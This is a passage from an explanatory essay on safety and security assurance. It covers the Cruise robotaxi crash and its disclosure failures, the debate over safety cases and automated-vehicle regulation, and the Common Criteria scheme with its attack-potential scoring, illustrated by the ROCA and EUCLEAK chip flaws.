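On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed the robotaxi's lane but was still in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

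Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. One of its cameras showed part of the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. The car stopped for the second time only because it registered a slipping wheel as a fault. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

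Under ISO 21448 this is a functional insufficiency, because no part had broken and the car did what it was designed to do after a side impact. Unusually, the hazardous behaviour was itself a safety measure. Engineers design automated vehicles to retreat to a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong, which often means stopping at the roadside, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or directly in front of it. A developer who had written down this assumption would have had to consider how the car could detect a person there.

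In his analysis of the crash, Koopman objects to this kind of automatic retreat in a complicated situation. He also points out that, in the seconds before the impact, the robotaxi accelerated from the light while a pedestrian was still on the road in the next lane, and did not slow down in response to the Nissan's collision. The third edition of UL 4600 had already warned developers about functions that switch on after a crash.

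Testing would probably not have exposed the problem. When Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet driving a million miles would have had a 1% to 10% chance of having one. An engineer could have found the problem without any driving by asking what might be under the car after a collision.

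When Cruise's staff met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman. At the meetings, the staff played a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, also left it out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no intention to deceive them.

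California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise is a weaker test of argument-based assurance than Nimrod. The two commissioned reviews covered the crash and the disclosure, not Cruise's own argument that its cars could drive without a human. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that argument left out the hazard or made an unsupported claim about it. California let the company decide how much of its reasoning to show.

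### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses Nimrod as a prominent example. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who must argue that their system is safe will collect reasons why it is. A message in the *NYTimes* thread on a system safety mailing list, evidently hers, adds that reviewers share the writers' bias, and that judging each argument on its merits takes more expertise than regulators can be expected to have. In the same thread, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the company only has to follow the process and has no evidence to select.

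*Safety Cases*, a defence of the method by three researchers in the field, dismisses some of the criticism but accepts that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing earlier research that describes an untainted safety case as extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

The usual safety-case diagrams can add to the problem. Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a chart in which a top claim, normally that the system is safe, branches into smaller claims, each ending in evidence. Haddon-Cave warns that starting from this claim can make the exercise self-fulfilling, and that a chart several yards long gives false comfort. Kelly, who developed the notation, makes a similar point about readers dazzled by complicated graphics.

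A second objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time achieving it. The problem is older than Nimrod. A former inspector of railways told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. UL 4600 is open to the same criticism, since its independent assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability. Such an audit could have found that 40% of the Nimrod hazards were open, if the auditor had read the reports, but it would not have found that "Tolerable" was the wrong label for H73.

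The most serious gap is in the evidence. Sujan and colleagues (2016), writing about healthcare, cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Leveson had claimed that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a reply to her paper, objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data he refers to start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show whether it reduced accidents.

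Better records might not settle the question either. Suppose an industry averaged one disaster every 20 years, and safety cases halved that rate. The chance of going 20 years without a disaster would rise from 37% to 61%, so a 20-year period without one would be only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

Wilkinson concedes that few rigorous studies exist and relies instead on a literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for the British safety regulator in 2003. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards, partly because some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Its findings on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits rather than accident counts. Wilkinson also had a stake in the subject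 because he helped develop the British offshore regime and designed Australia's offshore regulator.

No one can yet calculate how much confidence an assurance argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer, without a controlled experiment or historical study.

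### Independent challenge, defeaters and live indicators

Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator that challenges the safety case. The British and Australian offshore regimes work this way, and he complains that Leveson gives the regulator too little attention. Nimrod shows that an assessor needs the time and competence to disagree, and the power to stop the product from being used. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE, but it did not read the reports, and it was advising a customer that wanted the job finished.

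Leveson's alternative is prescriptive rules based on historical precedent, which require a record to draw on. She praises the American nuclear submarine programme, but Wilkinson points out that the navy runs a small number of similar boats, whereas offshore platforms belong to many companies and are often unique. Driverless cars are closer to the platforms. When the committees behind ISO 21448 and UL 4600 began work, no driverless fleet had enough of a record to base such rules on. A prescribed process would not have guaranteed a better result for the Nimrod either, since the ministry's team failed to follow its own safety management plan. A safety case can also be combined with some prescription. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform, recommended both.

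Other researchers want the safety argument itself to include challenges to its claims. Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires developers to record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that developers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. The aim is a judgement that no credible new information would overturn.

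For the Nimrod, the claim might have been that leaking fuel cannot reach the hot duct. An obvious defeater is that fuel can overflow during refuelling and run into the bay. Unless the engineers answered it with a test, someone would have had to sign a statement accepting the risk of a fire that the crew could not put out. Calling the aircraft "safe anyway" would not have answered the defeater. For Cruise, the claim is that pulling over is the safest response to a collision, and the defeater is that somebody may be under the car.

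The method depends on someone thinking of the defeater and being free to write it down. It would not have stopped BAE from hiding how much was unfinished. Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the British driving-software company Wayve, list confirmation bias, the handling of defeaters and the measurement of confidence among the remaining weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. Their remedy is a template that divides development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and checks each stage for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should make gaps easier to see, but they have not compared the accident records of products built with and without it.

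Many carmakers still write the safety argument last, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), so engineers tend to build it around the evidence they already have. The paper recommends starting the argument in the concept phase, developing it together with the vehicle and updating it after release. Engineers would then discover a missing test while there is still time to run it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate "soundness argument", in which the developer explains what it did to find weaknesses in its own case, for instance through independent reviews and defeaters. It also observes that the safety reports carmakers publish often only imply a line of argument.

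Live indicators, such as those UL 4600 requires, check a safety case against events. If someone had attached one to the claim that the Nimrod's hot-air ducts were sound, the rupture of November 2004 would have triggered it 22 months before XV230 was lost. Indicators would have done little for the woman in San Francisco, because a hazard nobody has thought of has no claim in the safety case and so no indicator. But an indicator on a broader claim, such as that the software classifies every collision correctly, might have helped if minor impacts had exposed errors first.

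### Driving laws that ask for a safety case

Regulators have gone ahead without better evidence. Loba and colleagues report that international rules already require a safety argument before an automated vehicle can get type approval, the official permission to sell a model.

The UN forum on vehicle regulations endorsed guidelines for automated driving systems in June 2024 and set 2026 as its target for turning them into binding rules. It planned two parallel texts, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The drafts combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring after release, so the authority can compare the manufacturer's argument with other evidence.

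The California rules under which Cruise operated relied mainly on the company's own certifications and on crash reports, and did not require a safety case. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed amendments that would require one in applications for driverless permits and extend the rules to heavy trucks.

US federal law does not require a safety case for an automated vehicle. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme, AV STEP, in which participants would have an independent assessor examine their safety case and safety management. Because the programme would be voluntary, a company with a poor safety case could stay out of it. A bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would make safety cases compulsory for manufacturers.

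Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not itself prescribe a safety case. It leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations, which the government planned to have in force in the second half of 2027. But the Act does limit a company's freedom to choose its own level of acceptable risk. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Cruise robotaxi did not meet that standard when it pulled away after hitting a pedestrian.

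The Act also addresses the kind of failure that followed the San Francisco crash. A company commits a criminal offence if it gives the authorities false safety information about its vehicles or withholds information they have required. The senior manager it nominated as responsible for that information can also be personally liable. The offence is more serious if it leads to a death or serious injury.

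## Grading how hard a product was examined: the Common Criteria

Developers of driverless cars can count crashes per mile, though they need hundreds of millions of miles to draw conclusions. Makers of security products have no comparable measure, because attackers do not strike at random. Suppose a programmer leaves a secret 12-digit maintenance code in an electronic lock. A tester who tries a million random codes has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and the lock may work perfectly for years. An attacker who reads the lock's firmware could find the code in an afternoon and open every lock of that model. A clean record is therefore poor evidence of security, and an unchanged product can become insecure overnight when somebody publishes a flaw.

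Governments still had to decide which products to trust with their secrets. The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, let them decide without measuring security. The maker states what security its product provides, a laboratory checks that claim to an agreed depth, and the certificate records the claim and the depth of the check separately.

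### The claim and the depth of the check

The target of evaluation is the part of a product that the laboratory examines. Suppose a USB stick encrypts its files and unlocks them when the owner types a six-digit PIN on its keypad. The maker could draw the target's boundary around the keypad, the chip and the chip's firmware, and leave out the software on the owner's computer.

The maker then writes a security target. It describes the threats (a thief who has the stick), the assumptions (the owner has not written the PIN on the case) and the security functional requirements, which state what the product must do. Part 2 of the criteria has a catalogue of templates for these requirements. The template for failed logins has blanks for the number of attempts and for what happens next, and the maker might fill in "ten" and "erase the key". The security target also contains security assurance requirements,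 which specify what evidence the maker must provide and what the laboratory must do with it. Like a safety case, a security target states claims and assumptions, but the maker has much less freedom in how to support them.

The maker has plenty of freedom in what to claim. If it left the ten-attempt limit out of the security target, the laboratory would have no such requirement to check. A protection profile reduces this freedom by setting requirements for a type of product, such as encrypted drives. Governments, buyers or groups of experts write the profile once, and many makers then follow it. Even so, ISO/IEC (2026) warn in the introduction to Part 1 that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods can lead to "meaningless evaluation results", and advise buyers to check what an evaluation covered.

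Assurance requirements come in seven ready-made packages, the evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each contains everything in the level below and adds to it:

| Level | Official name | Main additions to what the laboratory examines |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Behaviour against the specification, user guidance, published weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, the maker's own tests, delivery to customers |
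| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Security of the development sites, more thorough testing |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code and development tools |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | Internal structure of the software, a design in a restricted notation with defined meanings |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy, a complete mapping from design to code |
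| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal high-level design, with a proof that it matches the specification |

According to Common Criteria (2022), the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) scale balances the buyer's assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the maker's help, but at EAL4 the maker has to show the laboratory its source code.

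The levels grade the examination, not the product. If a stick's security target omitted the ten-attempt limit, its EAL6 certificate would be less useful to someone worried about theft than an EAL2 certificate that covered the limit. Makers may add requirements to a level but not drop any, and they usually advertise the result with a plus sign. Many smart-card makers claim EAL4 together with the most demanding vulnerability analysis, which the standard packages include only from EAL6. These EAL4 cards have to resist stronger attackers than ordinary EAL5 products do.

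### From security target to certificate

If the maker of the stick wants EAL4, it hires a laboratory that the national certification scheme has licensed. The evaluators begin with the security target, because it defines what they have to check. They then read the specification, the design and the source code and look for contradictions between them. They also repeat some of the maker's tests and add their own.

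They also normally visit the sites where the maker develops and produces the stick. The evaluation methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, includes a sample checklist for such visits. In the final draft by ISO/IEC (2022), the evaluators ask whether the fence can prevent an easy intrusion and conclude that it is "sufficiently strong and high". They also find an emergency exit that the maker had not listed, but nobody can open it from outside. The checklist gives no minimum height for a fence, so the verdict depends on the judgement of experienced people.

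The evaluators then take the attacker's side. The methodology groups possible weaknesses under five headings, which for the stick could mean:

- Bypassing: reading the memory chip directly, without entering a PIN.
- Tampering: disturbing the chip so that it skips a check.
- Direct attack: guessing PINs.
- Monitoring: working out the key from the chip's power consumption.
- Misuse: following instructions so unclear that owners keep the factory PIN.

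How hard evaluators search for weaknesses depends on the level. At EAL1 they look only for weaknesses that have already been published. At EAL4 they also follow up anything in the maker's documents that worries them, such as an unnecessarily complicated interface. From EAL5 they must plan a systematic search of all the design evidence. They must describe their penetration tests in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them. Mathematical weaknesses in the encryption algorithm are outside the scope of the criteria, so evaluators do not look for them, and each national scheme has to decide for itself which algorithms to accept.

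The laboratory sends its technical report to the certification body, usually a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In the United States, the National Security Agency runs the scheme. Certifiers review the laboratory's work and issue the certificate. ISO/IEC let each scheme choose how to do this, for example by having the evaluators present their findings or by redoing their work. Whether this review catches more than QinetiQ's did in the Nimrod case depends on how much of the work the certifiers read.

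The scheme publishes the certificate, a certification report and the security target, though the maker may first remove confidential details from the target. Buyers can read what the maker claimed and what assumptions those claims depend on. A company that follows UL 4600 can keep the equivalent documents private. The Common Criteria laboratory's full report, which describes how to attack the stick, stays confidential.

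The certificate applies to one version of the product. If the maker updates the firmware, it must either show that the change does not affect security or pay for a re-evaluation, so a product that needs frequent updates can easily end up on a version its certificate does not cover.

### Attack potential in place of a security measurement

Someone with enough time and money could probably break into almost any USB stick, so evaluators need a rule for deciding which weaknesses count. They estimate the effort and skill an attack requires (its "attack potential" in the criteria) and compare this with the level the maker has claimed.

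Suppose a thief steals the stick. If the owner chose the PIN at random, ten guesses give the thief one chance in 100,000. But an evaluator discovers that briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage at the right moment stops it from counting a wrong PIN. At one guess a second, the thief could then try all million PINs in less than 12 days, and would find the correct one in about six days on average. Finding the right moment takes two weeks of practice on a dozen sticks from a shop.

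The points below come from the final draft of the 2022 methodology:

| Factor | Points | This attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months | About 20 days | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | Proficient | 3 |
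| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Moderate: six days with the stolen stick, 12 practice sticks | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **15** |

A product fails if any successful attack scores below the minimum, which is 10 points at EAL1 to EAL3, 14 at EAL4, 20 at EAL5 and 25 at EAL6 and EAL7. The stick passes at EAL4 with one point to spare, but would have failed if its maker had claimed EAL5. The laboratory records the weakness in its confidential report as a "residual vulnerability", and the maker can sell the stick without repairing it.

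A small change in one estimate could reverse the result. If a second laboratory thought that a week of practice was enough, the attack would take 13 days and score 2 for time, for a total of 13, and the stick would fail at EAL4. Neither laboratory would necessarily have made a mistake, because evaluators often estimate what an attack would require without carrying it out in full.

The score can also fall after certification, even if the stick itself hasn't changed. If somebody started selling a cheap device that produces the voltage drop automatically, a layman with no practice could break into a stolen stick in about six days. The time would score 1, access would still score 4 and everything else would score 0, for a total of 5, which is too low for any level.

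### Where the points come from

ISO/IEC acknowledge that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for particular technologies. The methodology gives no data or derivation for them. They are best understood as a convention among professional evaluators.

Adding the points also fixes how much each factor counts relative to the others. Using an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, as much as extending an attack from one month to three. Needing knowledge that only a few of the maker's employees have adds 11 points, as much as extending an attack from two weeks to four months. An attack that takes ten years scores no more for time than one that takes seven months. There may be good reasons for each of these equivalences, but a committee with different experience could have chosen others and moved products across the pass mark.

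The score leaves out the attacker's motivation. ISO/IEC explain that, except in extreme cases, it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from motivation, and that the value of what a product protects is subjective. The score therefore estimates how hard an attack would be, not how likely anyone is to try it. A stick with holiday photographs gets the same rating as one with a bank's master keys. Unlike an accident rate, which can be used to calculate an expected number of deaths, the rating cannot be used to calculate an expected number of break-ins.

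ISO/IEC's own worked example shows how loosely people can apply the table. A system requires pass numbers of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences such as 4567. In the worst case, when the user chooses only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, less 14 sequences. A terminal locks after six wrong attempts, but its counter resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, or about 42 hours. The draft gives this attack a total of 1 point. But it also describes the attacker's access as easy, which adds a point under its own table, and it places the result below the lowest grade, Basic, although Basic starts at 0. These errors don't change the verdict here, because the mechanism is far too weak on any reading, but they would matter in a case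 closer to a grade boundary.

A more basic limit is that the score reflects the easiest attack the evaluators found, and somebody else may later find an easier one. An evaluation can therefore prove that a product is weak but only suggest that it is strong, and how strongly it suggests this depends on the evaluators' skill. ISO/IEC accept that the weaknesses evaluators happen to notice while doing other work depend on their knowledge and experience, and that this part of the search is "not reproducible in approach". UL 4600's list of prompts has the same limit.

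Still, the table gives certifiers a limit they can point to when they reject a product, and UL 4600's assessors have no such limit. It also divides a vague question into five narrower ones. A certifier who doubts the stick's score of 15 can ask why the laboratory thinks the practice takes two weeks, and can have somebody try it.

### Stable criteria and documents that change faster

New attacks appear much faster than ISO and IEC can revise a standard, so the criteria stay general. They require a product to resist an attacker with, for example, "Moderate" attack potential, and other documents explain what that means for a particular technology.

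Some of these are supporting documents, which show how to apply the criteria to one type of product. Common Criteria's *Publications*, the official list, divides them into mandatory documents and guidance. A laboratory must apply the mandatory documents for other governments to recognise the certificate. All the participating governments have a say in approving supporting documents. The list includes documents on network equipment, drive encryption and ways of fooling fingerprint readers.

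Smart cards have the most developed set. European certification bodies, laboratories and card makers jointly maintain a document on rating attacks against them. It has its own scale and scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. This matters for bank cards because a criminal may need months in a laboratory to break the first card and an hour for each one after that. When researchers publish a new way to disturb a chip, the group can take it into account without changing the criteria. As a result, two cards with the same level on their certificates may have faced quite different attacks if they were evaluated ten years apart.

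Protection profiles can change in the same way. International technical communities of manufacturers, laboratories and government experts write collaborative protection profiles for products such as firewalls and encrypted drives, and the accompanying tests. A community that learns of a weak internet protocol can remove it from the next version of its profile.

These communities test products differently from the smart-card laboratories, and the 2022 edition formally recognises both practices. A Technical Report by ISO/IEC (2022) on the changes calls them the attack-based and the specification-based approach. In the attack-based approach, evaluators search for weaknesses as an attacker would and rate what they find. In the specification-based approach, the laboratory checks whether the product passes the tests set out in the protection profile. The new Part 4 of the criteria provides a framework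 for writing such tests.

The 2022 edition also formalised "exact conformance", which usually accompanies specification-based evaluation. The security target must contain the requirements of the protection profile and nothing else. If the stick had a fingerprint reader that the profile did not cover, the maker could not include the reader in its claims. This makes certificates easy to compare, because every product has met the same requirements.

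Under the specification-based approach, a profile for the stick might require the laboratory to enter ten wrong PINs and confirm that the key is gone. Any laboratory would get the same result, and the stick would pass because the profile would not include a test with a falling supply voltage. An attack-based evaluation might find the weakness, but two laboratories may disagree about whether it matters, as the scores of 15 and 13 showed. Specification-based tests, which are closer to the crash-helmet test than to the safety case, work best once experts know how products of a type usually fail.

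Other changes in 2022 concern products with many suppliers. In a multi-assurance evaluation, the laboratory can examine different parts of a product to different depths, for instance examining the hardware that stores a smartphone's encryption keys more deeply than the phone as a whole. In a composite evaluation, a card maker builds on the certificate of another company's chip without seeing that company's secrets. The evaluators have to check that the chip's results are still up to date and then attack the finished card, because combining two sound parts can create a new weakness. This reuse works because the chip does not change, unlike a machine-learning model that developers fine-tune.

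### From the Orange Book to the 2026 edition

The separation of claims from depth took some time to emerge:

| Year | Document | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | "Orange Book" of the US Department of Defense | A single ladder, on which higher classes required both more security functions and closer examination |
| 1991 | European criteria from France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom | Separate treatment of functions and depth of examination |
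| 1996 | Common Criteria, version 1.0 | A merger of the American, Canadian and European criteria |
| 1999 | Version 2.1, also the first ISO/IEC 15408 | Publication as an international standard |
| 2006 | Version 3.1 | A single family of requirements for vulnerability analysis |
| 2022 | CC:2022 | Exact conformance, multi-assurance evaluation, a framework for writing tests |
| 2026 | New editions of ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045 | Mainly corrections and clearer terms |

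Version 3.1 went through five revisions before CC:2022 replaced it. Until then, the governments had written each version themselves and passed it to ISO and IEC, but in 2022 ISO and IEC published first.

The transition from version 3.1 is slow. Laboratories could begin ordinary evaluations under it until 30 June 2024. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide from an evaluation laboratory, they can still begin evaluations with exact conformance until 31 December 2026. Makers can use protection profiles written for version 3.1 until the end of 2027. The governments treat the EALs of different versions as equivalent, so a card maker can build on a chip that a laboratory evaluated under the older version.

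The 2022 text soon needed corrections. ISO marked Part 1 for revision on 27 October 2023, less than 15 months after publishing it (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO/PAS 8800 was marked for revision after only a slightly shorter time, although the 2022 text, unlike ISO/PAS 8800, revised a standard more than 20 years old. The governments also collected errors and disputed readings. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* grew from 188 pages (2024) to more than 250 in the next version (2025). Each entry is labelled as a mandatory correction, a recommended correction or a matter open for discussion. Evaluators must apply the latest version, so the governments can correct a full standard without waiting for an international ballot.

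ISO and IEC published the new Part 5, which contains the EALs, in April 2026, and the other four parts and the methodology in May. The foreword to Part 1 lists four main changes, none of which affects the basic scheme: updated terminology, a revised rule on how documents claim conformity to a package such as an EAL, more accurate wording on protection profiles that consist of several modules, and corrections.

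The new methodology may matter more to laboratories. ISO/IEC (2026) lists updated terminology and a review of the evaluators' individual tasks as its main changes. The foreword does not mention that the annex on vulnerability assessment is now normative, that is, binding. In the final draft of 2022, the annex with the points tables was informative, and its main table was "intended as a guide". The title, which used to refer only to a methodology, is now *Requirements and methodology for IT security evaluation*. An unproven convention has thus gone from guidance to requirement. This should make laboratories more consistent, but it adds no evidence that the attacks they rate as difficult are difficult in practice.

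### The limits on recognition since 2014

A certificate is more useful to a maker if other countries accept it. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates. This arrangement grew into the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement of 2000, which now has about 30 members, some of which issue certificates while the others only accept them. The members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. Above that level, a maker could need a separate evaluation in each country.

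Recognition requires governments to trust the judgement of laboratories they do not supervise. ISO/IEC list 20 matters that each national scheme may decide for itself, including which ways of searching for vulnerabilities are acceptable and how certifiers check a laboratory's work. The members inspect one another, for instance by "shadowing" a certification in another country, but they cannot follow every evaluation.

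In September 2014 a revised arrangement lowered the limit. Members now recognise certificates up to EAL2, plus requirements on how the maker handles flaws reported after the sale. They recognise assurance requirements up to EAL4 only if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, in which a technical community has agreed on the tests. A maker can still pay for an EAL4 or EAL6 evaluation without such a profile, but other members need to recognise only the part up to EAL2.

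The governments gained from the lower bar because differences of judgement between laboratories matter less there. The laboratories that scored the voltage attack on the stick at 15 and 13 disagreed about whether it met EAL4, where the minimum is 14, but both would have passed it at EAL2, where the minimum is 10. But an EAL2 certificate gives no assurance against a thief with two weeks and some specialised equipment.

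European governments went further in a separate agreement, under which they recognise one another's certificates for most products up to EAL4 and for smart cards and similar devices up to EAL7. An EU-wide certification scheme is now replacing that agreement. Governments could accept one another's deepest evaluations of smart cards because their certifiers, laboratories and card makers had spent years agreeing on how to rate attacks on the cards. No such shared practice existed for most other products.

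## Certified and still broken: the record of the Common Criteria

In 2017 and 2024, outside researchers broke certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon through flaws that several evaluations had missed. Certificates should be most reliable for chips like these, which are used in bank cards, passports and security keys, because they go through the deepest evaluations that the Common Criteria offer and their evaluators have the most practice in rating attacks.

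### ROCA: a shortcut in making keys

RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, relies on two large secret primes, p and q. The device publishes their product, N, and anyone who can split N into its factors can forge the owner's signature. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that Infineon's software library did not choose its primes freely. It built each one from a formula, probably to save time on a slow chip:

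p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of consecutive small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and is the same for all keys of similar length, so only k and a vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together have only 99 random bits. An attacker who knows only the public N can exploit this structure. Recovering a 1,024-bit key takes less than three months on one processor core. A 2,048-bit key takes less than 100 years on one core, or about five weeks on a thousand.

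M is a multiple of 11, and 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, so every prime from the library, and therefore every N, leaves a remainder of 1 or 10. Ordinary RSA keys leave any of ten remainders about equally often, so the chance that ten of them would all leave 1 or 10 is about one in ten million. An evaluator with ten public keys and a calculator could have noticed the pattern. The researchers found the flaw by studying such remainders in a large number of keys, without seeing any of the library's code.

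Some of the affected devices had certificates at EAL5+. The flawed code was in use by 2012 at the latest and went unnoticed for about five years or more, until the researchers told Infineon about it in February 2017. The researchers estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had a vulnerable key on their identity card. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new digital certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

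Nemec and colleagues partly blame secrecy, writing that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled files, without source code. This seems to conflict with the criteria, which require source code from EAL4 upwards, and it may describe the form in which card makers received the library. Their complaint about how attacks are scored is better founded. An attack is rated as more difficult if it requires secret knowledge of the product, so a maker gains by keeping its design hidden. Secrecy did not stop the attackers here, but it probably delayed the discovery of the flaw.

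The flaw may also have been outside the criteria's scope. Evaluators do not assess the mathematics of encryption algorithms, and RSA itself was sound. The library produced genuine primes, so a test that checked only whether the numbers were prime would have passed it. The laboratories' reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the evaluators checked.

The certificates did little to help users find out whether they had a problem. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an automated study of Common Criteria certificates, describes a memo sent to all EU members in June 2017 that named two vulnerable card products. Estonia's government did not learn that its own cards were affected until September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting. The certificates of the two products refer to certificates for their chips, but the Estonian card used a different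 chip with the same library, so only someone who started from the library could have identified the Estonian card.

It is harder to establish what happened to the certificates, because the public record does not show whether a certificate ended early over a flaw or expired on schedule. The M7892 B11, a chip that had carried the flawed library, received a new certificate at EAL6+ in 2020. A maker can replace a library and certify the chip again while the older cards stay in use.

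### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about eighty evaluations

The second flaw concerns elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA), which security keys use to log people in to websites. For each signature the chip picks a random number k, uses it once and keeps it secret. From k, its private key d, a public number r and the message's digest h, it computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where n is a public constant. The chip publishes r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can turn the equation round and calculate the private key: d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod n.

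Infineon's library found k⁻¹ through a chain of divisions whose duration depended on the numbers involved. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, timed them by holding an electromagnetic probe over the chip while it signed. Infineon had anticipated this kind of attack and multiplied k by a random mask first, but the mask was short enough for a computer to try every value. An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, equipment worth about €10,000 and a day of computing to copy the key. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a popular security key.

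The vulnerable chips had certificates up to EAL6+. By Roche's estimate, the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had gone undetected through about 80 evaluations, all with one of the two most demanding grades of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would have done so is 98%. Either each evaluation's chance was far smaller or the evaluations were not independent. Many were repeat evaluations of the same chip, and Janovsky and colleagues point out that the same laboratory usually does those.

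The laboratories can read the source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the algorithm from its emissions. Anyone with a probe could have seen the varying duration that first caught his attention. But nobody had published an attack on this type of division chain, and some researchers considered it safe. Evaluators who relied on known attacks had none to try, and they may have trusted the mask.

Publication made the attack much easier to carry out, judging by a rough score on the general points table (smart cards have their own scale). Roche worked on the attack on and off for two years. If that counts as more than six months (19 points) by an expert (6) with specialised equipment (4) and easy access to devices (1), the attack scores 30, high enough for the device to pass at EAL6. With his method and finished tools, the attack takes about a day and scores 11, too low for the device to pass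 at EAL4. Within months, a client asked the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce the attack (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

Infineon had a working patch by July 2024. But when Roche published in September, the new library had not yet passed an evaluation, as far as he knew, and the chip family in the YubiKey still had active EAL6+ certificates. Most devices in use cannot receive the patch. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched to its own library in May, but owners of older keys cannot update them. Roche advises them to keep using the keys, because the attack requires physical possession and a vulnerable key still protects against fake login pages.

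### What thousands of certificates show

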